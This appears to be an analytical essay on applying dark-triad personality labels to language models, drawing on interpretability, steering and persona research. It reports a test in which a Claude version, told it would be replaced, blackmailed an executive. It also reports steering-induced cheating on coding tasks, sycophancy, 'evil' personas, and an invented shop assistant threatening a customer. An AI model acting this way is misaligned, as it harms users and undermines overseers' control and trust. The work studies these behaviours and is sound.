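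The vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current text. The same "angry" vector could be active for a user's anger, a fictional character's or the assistant's own. It was active while Claude considered and refused a request to make a game more addictive for young people with low incomes. A monitor that treated every activation of this vector as a sign of a hostile model would have flagged this refusal.

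Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker felt an emotion but hid it or talked about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. The researchers concluded that if such a state exists, the model doesn't store it in a simple form that these methods can find. Claude can also draw on the earlier conversation whenever it generates a token, so an insult from twenty turns ago can affect a reply even if no "anger" has persisted.

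Changing these momentary states had a large effect on aggression. In one test, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The test used an early version of the model because the final one recognised such tests so readily that it never resorted to blackmail. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it by the same amount towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

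Steering the model slightly toward anger increased blackmail, but steering it strongly reduced blackmail, because the enraged model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with. Psychologists would call the first response proactive aggression and the second reactive aggression. Suppressing "nervous" made the model blackmail confidently, with few moral reservations. Someone who read only the transcripts might call the enraged model psychopathic and the confident one Machiavellian, although both had the same weights and differed only in how they were temporarily steered.

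Steering can also change a model's behaviour without showing in the tone of the transcript. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, Claude cheated in about 5% of runs when researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% when they strongly increased it. In the example they describe, the text showed no clear sign of desperation. In conversations with users, steering towards anger, fear or desperation made replies harsher, while steering towards "loving" made them more sycophantic. This fits the earlier evidence that a warmer model can be less willing to correct users.

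None of this rules out a lasting trait, because a trait can be a reliable response to a trigger. A model could have such a trait without persistent anger if its weights made it enter hostile states more readily than other models do. The models that Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned are reasonable candidates, since their weights changed. But those models gave brief answers to separate questions, so nobody knows whether an insult would affect the narcissistic version more than the Machiavellian one.

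Sofroniew and colleagues come closer to measuring such a tendency, though for ordinary assistant training. They gave the same prompts to versions of Claude from before and after this training. After training, vectors such as "spiteful", "obstinate" and "playful" were less active just before the model replied, and "brooding" and "gloomy" were more active. The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts, with a correlation of .90. Training had therefore shifted the model's reactions across many situations, towards quieter, gloomier emotions in general rather than away from any one of the three dark traits.

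## What it could mean to call a language model Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic

People who call a language model's threat psychopathic may mean different things. They may mean that the model has a lasting disposition to treat people this way, that it affects people as a psychopath would, or that it is playing a psychopathic character. They may also be using the word as a metaphor for a style of text. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

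In an invented example, a furniture shop uses a language model to answer complaints. Nobody has given the model a dark personality, and it is courteous in ordinary use. In one test, a researcher uses a script to play a customer who calls the assistant a useless machine and says he will post a bad review. The model replies, "Post it. I have your address and your order history, and nothing you buy here will ever arrive in one piece."

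### A lasting disposition

The most literal claim is that the model is psychopathic or narcissistic much as a person can be. The model needn't be conscious for this to be true. A disposition only has to show when something triggers it, so a model could be vindictive and still be courteous in nearly every conversation, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. If the claim is true, the model should give similar replies to similar triggers in new scenes, and do so more often than other models.

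Philosophers have recently defended parts of this position, though not for dark traits in particular. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the characters people talk to in chatbots plausibly do have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their test is whether we need to attribute a mind to something to predict efficiently and accurately what happens. Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man talks to in the film *Cast Away*, fails the test. So do the characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, because the players' minds explain the game more simply. Keeling and Street argue that no simpler explanation works for a conversation with a chatbot. Nobody could predict the shop assistant's next line from billions of weights, but assuming that it wants to stop the review is a workable guide.

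A sceptic could answer that the explanation "it is continuing the scene as such scenes usually go" is just as short and may predict the assistant's behaviour just as well. The two explanations predict different behaviour if the customer says the review is already online. An assistant that wants to stop the review should then drop the threat, while one that is continuing a familiar scene may well keep it.

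Even if Keeling and Street are right, the character they defend exists within a conversation, so it could want something in this quarrel without being vindictive in the next one. One threat is therefore not enough to show that the shop assistant has a vindictive disposition, though it could have one despite its courteous record. Someone who uses the label literally should treat the reply as a reason for more tests.

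### The same effect on people

In *When the market asks no price*, the clinical psychologist Niculescu (2026) describes a "dark triad without intent", meaning patterns of output that affect users as the human traits would, whether or not the chatbot has motives. Niculescu derives these patterns from the way developers train and sell chatbots. Training on human ratings rewards agreement, so the chatbot reflects users' opinions back at them ("narcissistic mirroring"). Agreement keeps people using the product, which serves the company's interests ("Machiavellian retention"). The chatbot also risks nothing and is unaffected by the user's suffering ("psychopathic detachment").

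Niculescu presents these as theoretical predictions, not results, and acknowledges that the studies reviewed in support were done for other purposes. In the most relevant one, an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with 1,604 people, those who had used a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right, yet they rated that chatbot as better. This is a real harm, but Niculescu's analogy requires it to resemble the harm a narcissistic friend or partner does, and nobody has shown that it does.

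The three patterns also match the human traits only loosely. People high in narcissism admire themselves, whereas this chatbot expresses admiration for the user. None of the patterns involves aggression.

In the furniture shop example, the angry customer was a script, so the threat frightened nobody, and a researcher would have to show it to real people to learn how it affects them. The courteous conversations were with real people. If the assistant's courtesy consisted of agreeing with whatever customers said, then under this meaning Niculescu's description would fit the model's everyday behaviour better than its one vicious reply.

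### A character with the trait

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe chatbots as playing characters. A model learns from novels, screenplays, interviews and much else, and continues a conversation as a fitting character might. The character can have goals and a temper, but they think the underlying model has neither, much as a novelist can write a murderer's lines without wanting anyone dead. They deny that the model is "some sort of Machiavellian entity" that plays parts for its own ends.

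They compare the character to the secret object in a game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it. A model gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The shop assistant may have had no fixed character either, and it might apologise if the researcher regenerated its last reply.

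On this account, the threat shows that a vindictive assistant was one of the characters that fitted the conversation, and that the script helped bring it out. The threat could still be harmful. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who has sent real money to a real bank account gets little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

Their paper concentrates on base models, which developers haven't yet trained to behave as assistants, and they warn that the distinction between model and character may start to break down after such training. This limits how far their account applies to current chatbots, whose developers try to give them one consistent character.

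### A metaphor for a style

"Psychopathic" can describe a reply that is calm, menacing and unconcerned about the other person, much as critics describe prose as "muscular". In this sense, the word fits the shop assistant's reply well enough, but using it makes no claim about what the model will write to the next customer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the assistant's reply isn't literally a threat, let alone a psychopath's threat. Most people would find this hard to accept, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye are denying only that the reply has a literal meaning. It could still frighten a customer, who would have good reason to call the shop.

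If "psychopathic" is only a metaphor for how a reply sounds, it gives no grounds for warning that the model is dangerous. A writer who wants to give that warning has to make one of the stronger claims and support it with evidence.

### The argument from motives

The main argument against using the labels literally has two premises:

1. Psychologists define the three traits partly by motives and feelings, such as the pursuit of one's own ends or a lack of concern for others.
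2. A transcript can't establish what a model wants or feels, or whether it wants or feels anything.

If both are true, a transcript can't establish that a model has any of the three traits.

A transcript is weaker evidence of motive when the speaker is a language model than when the speaker is a person. Nobody can observe another person's motives, but readers of a human quarrel already know that both speakers have wants and feelings, so they only have to infer which ones. People disagree about whether a model has any.

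Psychopathy raises a further problem because it is defined partly by a lack of concern for others. If that lack were enough, every machine without feelings would be partly psychopathic. Niculescu's "psychopathic detachment" has this weakness. It would apply equally to kind and cruel chatbots, so it can't distinguish between them.

A defender of the labels can reply by defining them without reference to motives. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) define a machine's personality by its relatively stable patterns of behaviour and make no claim about its experience. Chalmers's vocabulary in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* suits this approach, since he attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the systems people talk to. The shop assistant has a quasi-desire to stop the review if it behaves as though it wants to, whether or not it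 actually wants anything. On this approach, narcissism is a tendency to respond to slights with more hostility than to other provocations. Transcripts can be evidence of that tendency, so the argument from motives no longer applies.

However, setting motives aside, as this reply does, leaves only the pattern of behaviour, which has to hold across prompts. Almost any model will write threats under some prompt, so merely being able to write them can't count as a trait. The trigger must be one that the trait specifies, and irrelevant details, such as whether the customer bought a sofa or a bed, should make little difference.

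It is harder to say how much variation a trait allows. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave models the same Big Five descriptions in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone upset. High and low scorers differed more clearly, as assessed by a model judge, in the small talk and the joint decision than in the other two settings. Han and colleagues interpret this through Whole Trait Theory, which defines a trait as a range of momentary states with a fairly stable average. For example, an outgoing person may be quieter at a funeral but still be outgoing. By that standard, a model that is courteous by default and vicious in one quarrel could be expressing the same trait in both cases.

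However, highly agreeable characters scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive-emotion words in all four settings, and disagreeable ones scored 4.6 or 4.7. Most people would surely use fewer happy words in an angry dispute than in small talk. These characters seem to have kept the same vocabulary in every setting, which looks more like a style than a disposition that responds to its surroundings.

Human categories can mislead even when the scores are accurate. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 a set of tests, including the SD3, several times over about six weeks. Its answers varied more than she would expect from a humanlike personality. They also resembled the answers of a person with low self-esteem and marked dissociation from reality, although its replies seemed upbeat. But Speed had asked the model to pretend that it wasn't an AI, so some of the apparent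 dissociation may have come from following that instruction.

Her warning against anthropocentrism, or judging everything by human standards, doesn't depend on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. She also considers that an intelligence might be so unlike ours that people wouldn't know which behaviours to look for. In that case, tests for three human traits could miss the behaviours that matter most.

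### What would have the trait?

A disposition attributed to "the model" could belong to the weights, which are the same in every conversation, to the assistant character that developers train the model to present, or to the single conversation in which the threat appeared. The choice among these affects how a researcher should count the evidence.

| What has the trait | 1,000 runs of the furniture quarrel | The courteous conversations |
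|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1,000 tests of one subject | The same subject without the trigger |
| A character | Tests of whichever character appeared in each run | Possibly a different character |
| One conversation | 1,000 subjects, each tested once | Other subjects |

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare such candidates to ask which of them, if any, could be a mind. They repeat Chalmers's objection to choosing the weights, which is that the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Chalmers prefers the thread of a conversation. That may be a sensible answer to whom a user is talking to, but it suits personality traits badly, because traits must last and a quarrel of fifteen turns is too short for anything in it to count as lasting.

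Characters are more promising. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that can recur and that others can recognise. They tested how a persona persists within a conversation, using the open model Qwen 3 32B and a dialogue that had led it to present itself as a conscious being. Without changing the text, they shifted the activations stored from the model's earlier replies towards the ordinary assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a ghost in the machine with the original activations and a language model with the shifted ones. The result, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that a persona depends on more than the text of the conversation, but it doesn't suggest that the persona would return in a new conversation.

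Research on emergent misalignment provides the best evidence of a dark persona that recurs. Beckmann and Butlin report that Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice or on risky extreme sports, and that both kinds of training shifted the models in nearly the same internal direction, towards what researchers call an "evil" persona. Other work suggests that once a conversation has brought out this persona, it is hard to steer the model back.

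This is good support for a lasting dark disposition, but poor support for three separate ones. The personas for which Beckmann and Butlin find at least partial evidence are the assistant, the evil persona and the one that claims to be conscious. Nobody has yet found separate Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic personas, and training models on each trait separately also made them darker in much the same way.

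They also distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. In work by Berczi and Kim that they cite, an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, while a model that had gone deeper into the character did not. The researcher in the furniture example could test for this difference by interrupting the quarrel after the threat with an unrelated request that a well-behaved assistant would refuse. A polite refusal would suggest that the threat was only part of a role. If the model complied, the quarrel had probably changed its wider behavior as well as its tone.

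The courteous assistant and the vicious one may not be the same individual. Beckmann and Butlin mention Phineas Gage, a railway worker who became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his brain. People usually regard him as one man whose personality changed. But on one view they take seriously, when the persona changes within a conversation, one mind literally replaces another. If so, a score averaged across the two assistants would not accurately describe either.

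### Plainer words and a questionnaire for machines

Researchers can avoid much of this by describing what they observed. Suppose the shop assistant threatened the customer in 40 of 100 runs after an insult, in 2 of 100 after a polite complaint, and in 38 of 100 after an insult from a customer who had already posted the review. These figures would support "retaliates after insults" but not "threatens customers to protect the shop", because the assistant made threats almost as often when it was too late to prevent the review.

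A description like this names the trigger, and one more experiment could refute it. It isn't entirely neutral, since "retaliates" suggests a reason and "threatens" suggests an intention. Researchers can deal with this by defining each act according to how a competent reader would understand the model's words, as they already do when coding transcripts.

However, a long list of such descriptions is unwieldy, and none of them predicts how a model will behave in other kinds of scene. A trait word would be useful if the same models tended to fit several of the descriptions. For example, if models that retaliated after insults also boasted and overrated their own work, "narcissistic" would summarize all three behaviours, and a model that showed two of them would be worth testing for the third.

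Dregger and colleagues offer an alternative, a questionnaire designed to describe the personality of machines. People fill it in after using a chatbot or watching a video of one, so it measures how they perceive the system. The researchers began with 90 statements and ran three experiments with 395 people in total. In two of them, statements about manipulation, control and intrusiveness formed a group that the researchers hadn't planned, and they named it Machiavellianism. The group includes "The system lies to the user" and "The system gives me the feeling of being monitored". The other experiment had only 88 participants and produced no stable groups.

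In an experiment where 135 people used a chatbot to check suspicious emails, this scale had a Cronbach's alpha of .84. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the statements on one scale, and values above about .7 are usually acceptable. A standard Big Five questionnaire about the same chatbots had alphas of only .25 to .53, and its statements didn't form the expected five groups. People's judgements of a machine evidently don't group into the same traits as their judgements of themselves, which is a good reason to be wary of applying human scales to machines.

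The Machiavellianism scores in that experiment depended partly on how inclined the raters were to anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, mental states and behaviour to things that aren't human. This inclination accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores after the researchers had allowed for other factors. The scores did not differ significantly between chatbots, even though the prompt for the most robotic one also asked for intrusive, monitoring behaviour. An earlier experiment on humour found no significant link between anthropomorphism and Machiavellianism scores, so the effect needs to be replicated. If it is, a high score may depend as much on the user's tendency to anthropomorphise as on the chatbot's behaviour.

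The questionnaire isn't designed to measure aggression, either. It has no statement about threats, and it counts jokes at the user's expense as humour. It is more useful for finding out whether customers feel manipulated than how a model behaves in a quarrel.

Asking models about themselves cannot easily replace observing their behaviour. Dregger and colleagues discuss a questionnaire that Contreras derived from models' own answers. Its scales, such as deference and boldness, were highly reliable but generally did not predict the behaviour that human observers saw.

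### What the labels cost, and what they are good for

Most obviously, the labels encourage anthropomorphism. Someone who hears that a shop's AI assistant is a psychopath will probably expect it to bear grudges, plan ahead and feel no remorse. None of that follows from one reply, or even from a high rate of threats.

People may also misjudge the remedy. Developers can retrain a model or take it offline, which nobody can do to a person. Niculescu mentions that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was severely sycophantic, yet considers a dark triad without intent more dangerous than the human kind because nobody can confront it, shame it or persuade it to change. Blaming the machine's character can also distract from the people responsible for the machine. In the example, the shop chose the model, wrote its instructions and gave it customers' addresses.

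The labels could also harm people. Psychopathy and narcissism are close to clinical diagnoses, and a headline about a psychopathic chatbot uses a word that describes some people to mean "menacing". How much this adds to the stigma they already face is uncertain and may be very little, but even a small risk is unnecessary when "threatening" describes the text just as well.

The best argument for keeping the labels is that they suggest experiments. Each trait comes with a claim about what triggers hostility, which gives researchers something to vary that a list of hostile acts does not. Shanahan and colleagues describe an experiment that would suit Machiavellianism, in which a crooked dealer has prompted a chatbot to overcharge for cars. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A chatbot that plays the dishonest dealer well should lie to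 each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know, while one that makes things up will give widely varying answers when the researcher repeats the question. The researcher can play both buyers without making any claim about the chatbot's motives. Calling the chatbot Machiavellian adds the prediction that it should stop lying when there is nothing to gain from it.
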